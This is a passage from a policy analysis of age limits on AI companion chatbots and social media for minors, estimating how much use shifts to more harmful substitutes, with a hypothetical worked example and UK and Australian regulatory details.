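Finally, before it has any results, the regulator should publish the findings that would make it act. One useful measure is the share of the prevented harm that reappears on substitutes, which is the diversion ratio multiplied by how harmful the substitute is relative to the restricted service. In the worked example the diversion ratio is 0.40, so if the substitute is 1.5 times as harmful per hour, the share is 0.60. A regulator might promise to review which services the rule covers if the share passes 0.5 in two surveys in a row, and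 to reconsider the rule itself if it passes 1, the point where the added harm on substitutes cancels the harm prevented. It should count any extra harm from false ages separately and add it to the share.

The published plan should also specify what the regulator will do if the data are inconclusive. If the estimate is 0.6 but the confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3, the study has not shown whether the rule works or backfires. The regulator could commit to sampling more children who lost access, retesting the most popular substitutes and reporting within three months.

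## How AI rules can allow for substitution

Monitoring can show that users have moved, but only after the government has chosen which services to cover and how to check ages. Estimates made during drafting are rougher, but they can show which version of a rule is likely to shift the most use to harmful substitutes.

### Estimating the shift beforehand

A list of possible substitutes should begin with what users already have. Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, some of them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A teenager who loses a companion app therefore probably already has a general assistant and can switch to it without installing anything. A list limited to apps sold as companions would leave out these general assistants.

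Regulators can find less obvious substitutes by searching as a teenager would, such as for a similar app with no age check, and by reading forums where users recommend alternatives. When Australia's under-16 social media ban began, downloads of less mainstream apps such as RedNote, Yope and Lemon8 spiked, according to an article by the information scientist Lisa Given on the legal blog Inforrm.

The next step is to ask users what they would do with the hours they spend on the app if it stopped accepting them next month. The answers should include getting back in with a false age and doing something offline. If respondents divide their hours among these options, the totals give an expected diversion ratio for each substitute.

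Savanta surveyed 9,017 people aged 10 to 21 for the British government before its planned social media rule for under-16s. In *Children’s Wellbeing Online*, 32% expected children to go to other websites or apps if social media admitted only over-16s, and 48% expected some to try to get round the rule. These are predictions about children in general, and they do not show how many children each respondent expected to switch. Asked what they would do more of without social media, 63% said watching television or films, the most common answer. Respondents could name several activities, so the percentages do not show how they would divide their time.

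People also predict their own behaviour badly. Australian teenagers' survey answers implied that about 15% would stay off the banned platforms, but within two months only about 5% were doing so. A regulator should therefore calculate what happens if fewer people stop than say they will.

A pilot can test some of these predictions. DSIT assigned about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to a control group or one of three limits for four weeks: 15 minutes a day on each social media app, removal of the apps, or a curfew from 9pm to 7am. Some teenagers tried to get round the limits or negotiate. The curfew did not change daytime use much, which suggests that teenagers did not make up the lost hours the next day. These findings come from interviews, and phone logs could have shown which other apps teenagers used more.

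When a pilot limits social media for only some teenagers, their friends stay on the platforms, so the teenagers lose more by giving up an app than they would if the limit applied to everyone. People mostly use companion chatbots alone, so a pilot that limits chatbots would better predict the effects of a general rule.

Past interruptions in service also provide evidence of substitution. Suppose a chatbot goes down for a day and loses 10,000 hours of use, while a rival gains 1,500 more than usual. The diversion ratio is 0.15. This probably underestimates diversion under a permanent rule, because many users will wait for the service to return during an outage.

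When a company retires a model or feature, users have no reason to wait for it to return, but few need to switch apps because the company usually offers a replacement in the same one. The closest precedents for a limit on AI companions are Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and Doubao's withdrawal of custom characters in July 2026. Device-panel records from the weeks around those dates could show which apps gained users, though for Character.AI the panel would have to include minors.

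### A worked example: companion chatbots

Suppose a government plans to bar under-18s from companion chatbots, and its first draft names the three largest apps, where teenagers spend a hypothetical 100,000 hours a week. The government asks these teenagers what they would use instead. It also pays testers to pose as teenagers on each substitute and rate how harmful an hour there is compared with an hour on the named apps, which counts as 1.

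| Where the hours go | Thousand hours | Harm per hour | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same apps, under a false age | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| General assistants | 24 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Smaller companion apps | 16 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Foreign sites without safeguards | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Models on a home computer | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Nowhere, because use stops | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 101 |

The rule raises total harm slightly above its original level of 100, even though 30% of the hours stop. The named apps lose 80,000 hours, and 50,000 of those move to substitutes, a combined diversion ratio of 0.625. By the earlier break-even formula, the substitutes would have to be 1.6 times as harmful on average to cancel the gain. They are 1.52 times as harmful, which would leave a small gain, but the extra harm under false ages outweighs it.

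Foreign sites receive 8% of the hours but cause almost a third of the remaining harm. If they were three times as harmful as the named apps instead of four times, the total harm would be 93. The government should therefore test those sites especially carefully before it finalizes the rule.

The same calculation can compare other drafts. Suppose the rule also covers the smaller companion apps, they comply, and their 16,000 hours spread over all the other answers, including false ages, in proportion to each answer's hours. Suppose search engines then stop listing the foreign sites, and half the hours going there end. The government could instead keep the first draft but let the named apps offer a teenage version without sexual content or pressure to keep chatting. Suppose this version is half as harmful per hour and keeps 40,000 of the hours, drawn from every other answer in proportion to its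 hours.

| Draft | Total harm if the survey answers are right | Total harm if half the hours expected to stop come back |
|---|---|---|
| Three named apps | 101 | 123 |
| All companion apps | 92 | 117 |
| All companion apps, and foreign sites dropped from search results | 73 | 97 |
| Three named apps, with a teenage version | 81 | 89 |

The last column assumes the returning hours spread in proportion over the places where use continues. In that case, only the last two drafts reduce harm, and the teenage version does best because less of its benefit depends on people stopping. But if the teenage version were as harmful as the original app, total harm would be 101 again.

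The table counts only hours that began on the three named apps. The wider drafts would also affect teenagers who already use the smaller apps, so a full estimate would have to include their hours.

### Naming services or defining them

The perimeter of a rule is the set of services, models or users it covers. A rule that lists services by name is easy to understand, but users can also see which services it leaves out. A rule that defines services by function can cover ones that do not exist yet, although companies will dispute whether their services fit the definition.

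Australia's definition depends largely on purpose. According to DSIT, social interaction must be the sole or a significant purpose of a service, and the service must also let users post and have features such as a recommendation algorithm or an endless feed. eSafety listed ten platforms that were covered and ten that probably were not, including Discord, Roblox and YouTube Kids. The government later announced a rule extending the definition to services with "addictive or otherwise harmful design features", according to Given.

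Britain said in June 2026 that it would use Australia's model, but the regulations it put before Parliament on 8 December rely more on a service's features. *Childhood first* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, explains that from 26 May 2027, under-16s may not have accounts on services that show them other users' content and have an infinite feed. The limit also applies to services that have other people's content, prominent ways to interact, and persuasive features such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms.

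Ofcom will publish the list of services in May. The government expects it to include nine large platforms, along with Discord and Pinterest. Discord and Pinterest were not on Australia's list, and Australian children may have moved to them. Pinterest use rose in eSafety's survey, and a commercial survey reported moves to Discord. The British list would therefore cover two possible substitutes from the start. How quickly it covers new ones will depend on how often Ofcom updates it.

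A platform can also leave the scope of the British rules by dropping the features that put it there, for example by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). If the infinite feed causes the harm, this is a good result, because children stay on a safer service. But if the harm comes from strangers' messages, the company has escaped the rules without protecting anyone.

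Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, told Politics.co.uk that platforms could recategorise themselves and that children might move to smaller, possibly more harmful ones. The government plans further regulations by May 2027 to stop under-16s from livestreaming or talking to strangers. These would apply to every service with those features unless the government is satisfied that a service can manage them safely, so a child who left TikTok for a game would face the same limits.

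DSIT plans to regulate chatbots by both purpose and features. Under-18s would have no access to chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children could still use general chatbots without an age check, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction. A teenager who switched from a sexual companion app to a general assistant would therefore face the same limit. That limit is harder to enforce on a general assistant, because a model may block a request in one wording and allow it in another, so a regulator would have to keep testing.

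A government can regulate close substitutes all at once or in stages. Regulating them all at once gives users less time to get used to a substitute, and blocking many piracy sites at once worked better than blocking one. But regulating all the substitutes at once also subjects small developers to the rules and gives the regulator far more services to inspect.

Phasing in a rule lets the regulator start with the largest services and correct mistakes before extending it. A published trigger could shorten the delay before the rule reaches smaller services. For example, the limit could extend automatically to any companion app with more than 50,000 users under 18. Small companies may not know how many users under 18 they have, or may not want to say, so the regulator would need another source of data, such as a device panel.

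### Where to put the check

Most current rules require each service to check its users' ages. Ofcom counted more than 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. A service can limit one feature by age and leave the rest open. But users may have to prove their age again at each new service, and services that ignore the law will not check.

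A check on the device hinders VPN users, but it doesn't stop people from moving to services that ignore its signal. A device can also block content itself, without the service's cooperation. In June 2026 the British government told companies to put technology on children's phones that detects nude images and blocks them before a child can share or view them. Such blocking could work even on an app that nobody has regulated yet. The drawbacks are that the software inspects private images and can protect children only on devices set up for them.

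App stores can withhold companion apps from minors' accounts. This would stop many casual moves to a smaller app, but minors could still use that app in a web browser. Ofcom will consider protections in app stores in a report due by January 2027.

Search engines matter most for services that teenagers do not yet know about. In the worked example, removing the foreign sites from search results cut harm by 19 units, nearly as much as the teenage version did. However, removing too many sites also hides lawful services from adults, and teenagers can still reach a removed site through a link shared in a group chat.

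Payment companies could refuse to serve companion sites that ignore the rule. This might work better for chatbots than for pornography, because a chatbot company pays for computing every time someone sends a message and may struggle to cover that cost with advertising. But free sites would remain, and card companies might drop lawful adult services to avoid trouble.

Payment can also be evidence of age. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) explains that many British adults will not need a new check if their account has a credit card attached, is more than 16 years old, or is linked to an email address whose owner has already proved their age. These signals help long-standing users more than adults opening a first account.

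The age limit affects which age checks will work. People just over 18 are more likely to have documents than people just over 16, and face-scanning software cannot reliably tell 15 from 16. DSIT plans to make reusable proofs of age easier for 16- and 17-year-olds to get. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October to help Parliament judge the options.

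### Enforcement, safer alternatives and review dates

Companies that obey a rule may lose customers to those that do not. Ofcom found that the direct costs of age checks were not prohibitive, but that many adult sites lost revenue when their traffic fell, particularly those that rely on advertising. Slow enforcement therefore rewards companies that don't comply, and a regulator should prepare its first cases before the rule takes effect.

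The regulator should also choose its cases by how much harm they could prevent. In the worked example, users spent half as many hours on the foreign sites as on the smaller companion apps, but the foreign sites did more harm. In Britain, Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A foreign company with no assets in Britain may ignore a fine, so Ofcom may have to act through search engines, payment companies or internet providers instead.

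techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that displacement is not a reason to reject the under-16 rule. It wants the government to publish an enforcement strategy that covers foreign operators and decentralised services, which no single company controls. That would also help companies that comply, since their rivals could not profit as easily from ignoring the law.

A safer lawful alternative gives users less reason to look for an unregulated one. DSIT's plan leaves general chatbots open to children but requires breaks for under-18s, and experts will advise on their length and frequency. If the breaks are too long, a teenager in the middle of a conversation may open another app.

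Another option is a protective setting that users can turn off. In an Ofcom experiment with a mock social media platform, 95% of participants, including 13- to 15-year-olds, kept the safer defaults. People may behave differently on a real service they care about, and the most attached users are probably the most likely to turn the protection off.

Governments also need to protect children who stay on a restricted service. LifeLab, a University of Southampton programme that responded to the British consultation, warned that companies might remove protections for young users, assuming they had left. Children who remained could then be more exposed than before. Platforms could reduce this risk by keeping teenage safety settings on accounts whose users' ages are uncertain, although some adults would then lose features until they proved their age.

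A review date lets a government change what a rule covers if the first estimates turn out wrong. DSIT has asked Ofcom to report on circumvention within the first year of the under-16 rule. Ofcom has also promised a report on displacement in that year, according to *UK to ban social media for under 16s*, an account of the plan by the law firm Slaughter and May. One year is long enough to find a popular substitute that the rule missed, but perhaps too short to see whether younger children grow up without the restricted service. Companies that expect a review to end the rule may also delay compliance until then.

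### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no company can check that person's age, and a device's age signal has no effect unless the software responds to it. In the worked example, these models account for only 2,000 of the 100,000 hours, but their share could grow if installation becomes easier.

Companies also run open-weight models on their own servers. A company that offers one as a companion has the same control over it as any other chatbot operator, so a rule can apply to whoever provides the service, regardless of who trained the model. App stores can also treat apps with downloadable companions the same way they treat apps with online ones.

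Hosting sites, where developers publish model files, can remove versions that someone has altered for a prohibited use, or ask for proof of age before a download. Either step would mainly hinder casual users. Requiring proof of age would also reduce the privacy of researchers who now download models anonymously.

The developer has the most control before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, test what the model does after someone has stripped out its refusals, and delay or cancel publication. These steps work better for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, than for companionship. Warm conversation and a good memory for what the user has said make a model both a good companion and a useful assistant, so a developer cannot easily remove the companionship without making the assistant worse.

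Limits on release can also lead users to switch to models from other countries. If one government stops its developers from publishing a model and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable one, most people who wanted the first can use the second. The main benefit of the limit is then a delay, as with Mythos Preview. Governments could lengthen that delay by agreeing on common tests for release, but laboratories in countries outside the agreement could still publish.

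Gomes argues for a supervised alternative in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and the argument applies here too. A teenager who can talk to a reasonably safe chatbot on a phone has little reason to install a private model. Access to such a chatbot would not deter someone who wants to do something prohibited, such as making sexual images of a classmate, so the law may have to punish the act itself.

### Objections to displacement arguments

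Governments have been more willing to acknowledge the risk of displacement than to estimate its size. In its June statement, DSIT accepted that a ban might encourage children to move to less safe parts of the internet. It pointed to the existing online safety law and planned limits on other services, but did not estimate how many children would move. In July it listed moves to riskier VPN companies among the concerns about an age limit on VPNs.

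Experts quoted in Police Professional's *Under-16 social media ban raises fears over online displacement* (2026) warned that grooming would be harder to detect in less moderated spaces. Their concern is the harm per hour spent in those spaces, which can matter even if few children move there. But judging whether that harm outweighs the benefit of a ban requires an estimate of how many would move.

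Companies and campaigners can also cite displacement to argue against any rule they dislike. Consumer Choice Center's *New Evidence Shows Social Media Bans Fail to Protect Young Users* reports that 61% of Australians aged 12 to 15 who had used social media before the ban could still access at least one account. The group suggests that bans "may instead drive activity underground". But the figure shows noncompliance or circumvention on the restricted platforms, not a move underground, and better enforcement might reduce both.

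Regulators can test a displacement claim by asking whoever makes it to name the substitute and estimate what share of use would move there and how much more harmful it is. A company that cannot answer may still be right, but its claim alone should not stop a rule. Companies often hold the best evidence, since their records show what users did after earlier changes to age limits or features, and regulators could require them to provide it.

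A rule can also help even when most users get around it. The second draft in the worked example reduces harm by 8% if the survey answers are right, although 64% of the hours continue somewhere. For a severe harm, an 8% reduction may be worthwhile. But because the benefit is small, the burden on users who were not being harmed matters more.

Rules may also change what people consider normal. DSIT says it wants to "reset norms" and compares social media with alcohol, which society already treats as unsuitable for children. It expects the change to be hard for children who already use the platforms. If the change works, children who are now seven or eight will benefit most, and early diversion figures won't show this benefit.

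After Australia's social media ban, fewer children thought that most people their age used the platforms, but adherence among 14- and 15-year-olds collapsed within months. A government that relies on changing norms should therefore say what would count as success. It could track whether each new group of 13-year-olds opens fewer accounts than the last. Without such a measure, it could defend a failed rule indefinitely by saying that norms take time to change.

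Extending restrictions to cover substitutes has its own drawbacks. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on a Proposed Social Media Ban for Under 16s* (2026) argues that age checks amount to digital ID checks and would end online anonymity for adults as well as children. In a study of Australia's ban cited by Given, 51% of the young people it restricted reported a significant drop in their access to news. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency, in evidence to the British consultation, that she would probably struggle quite a lot without an AI chatbot.

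Extending a rule to more products can also increase harm if it closes off the safest substitute. In the worked example, 24,000 hours of use move from the named apps to general assistants, where they cause only 12 units of harm. Suppose the first draft also barred under-18s from those assistants, and the 24,000 hours spread proportionally across teenagers' other responses to the rule. Total harm would rise from 101 to 117 units, because more teenagers would use false ages, smaller companion apps and foreign sites. Adults might also have to prove their age to use an assistant.
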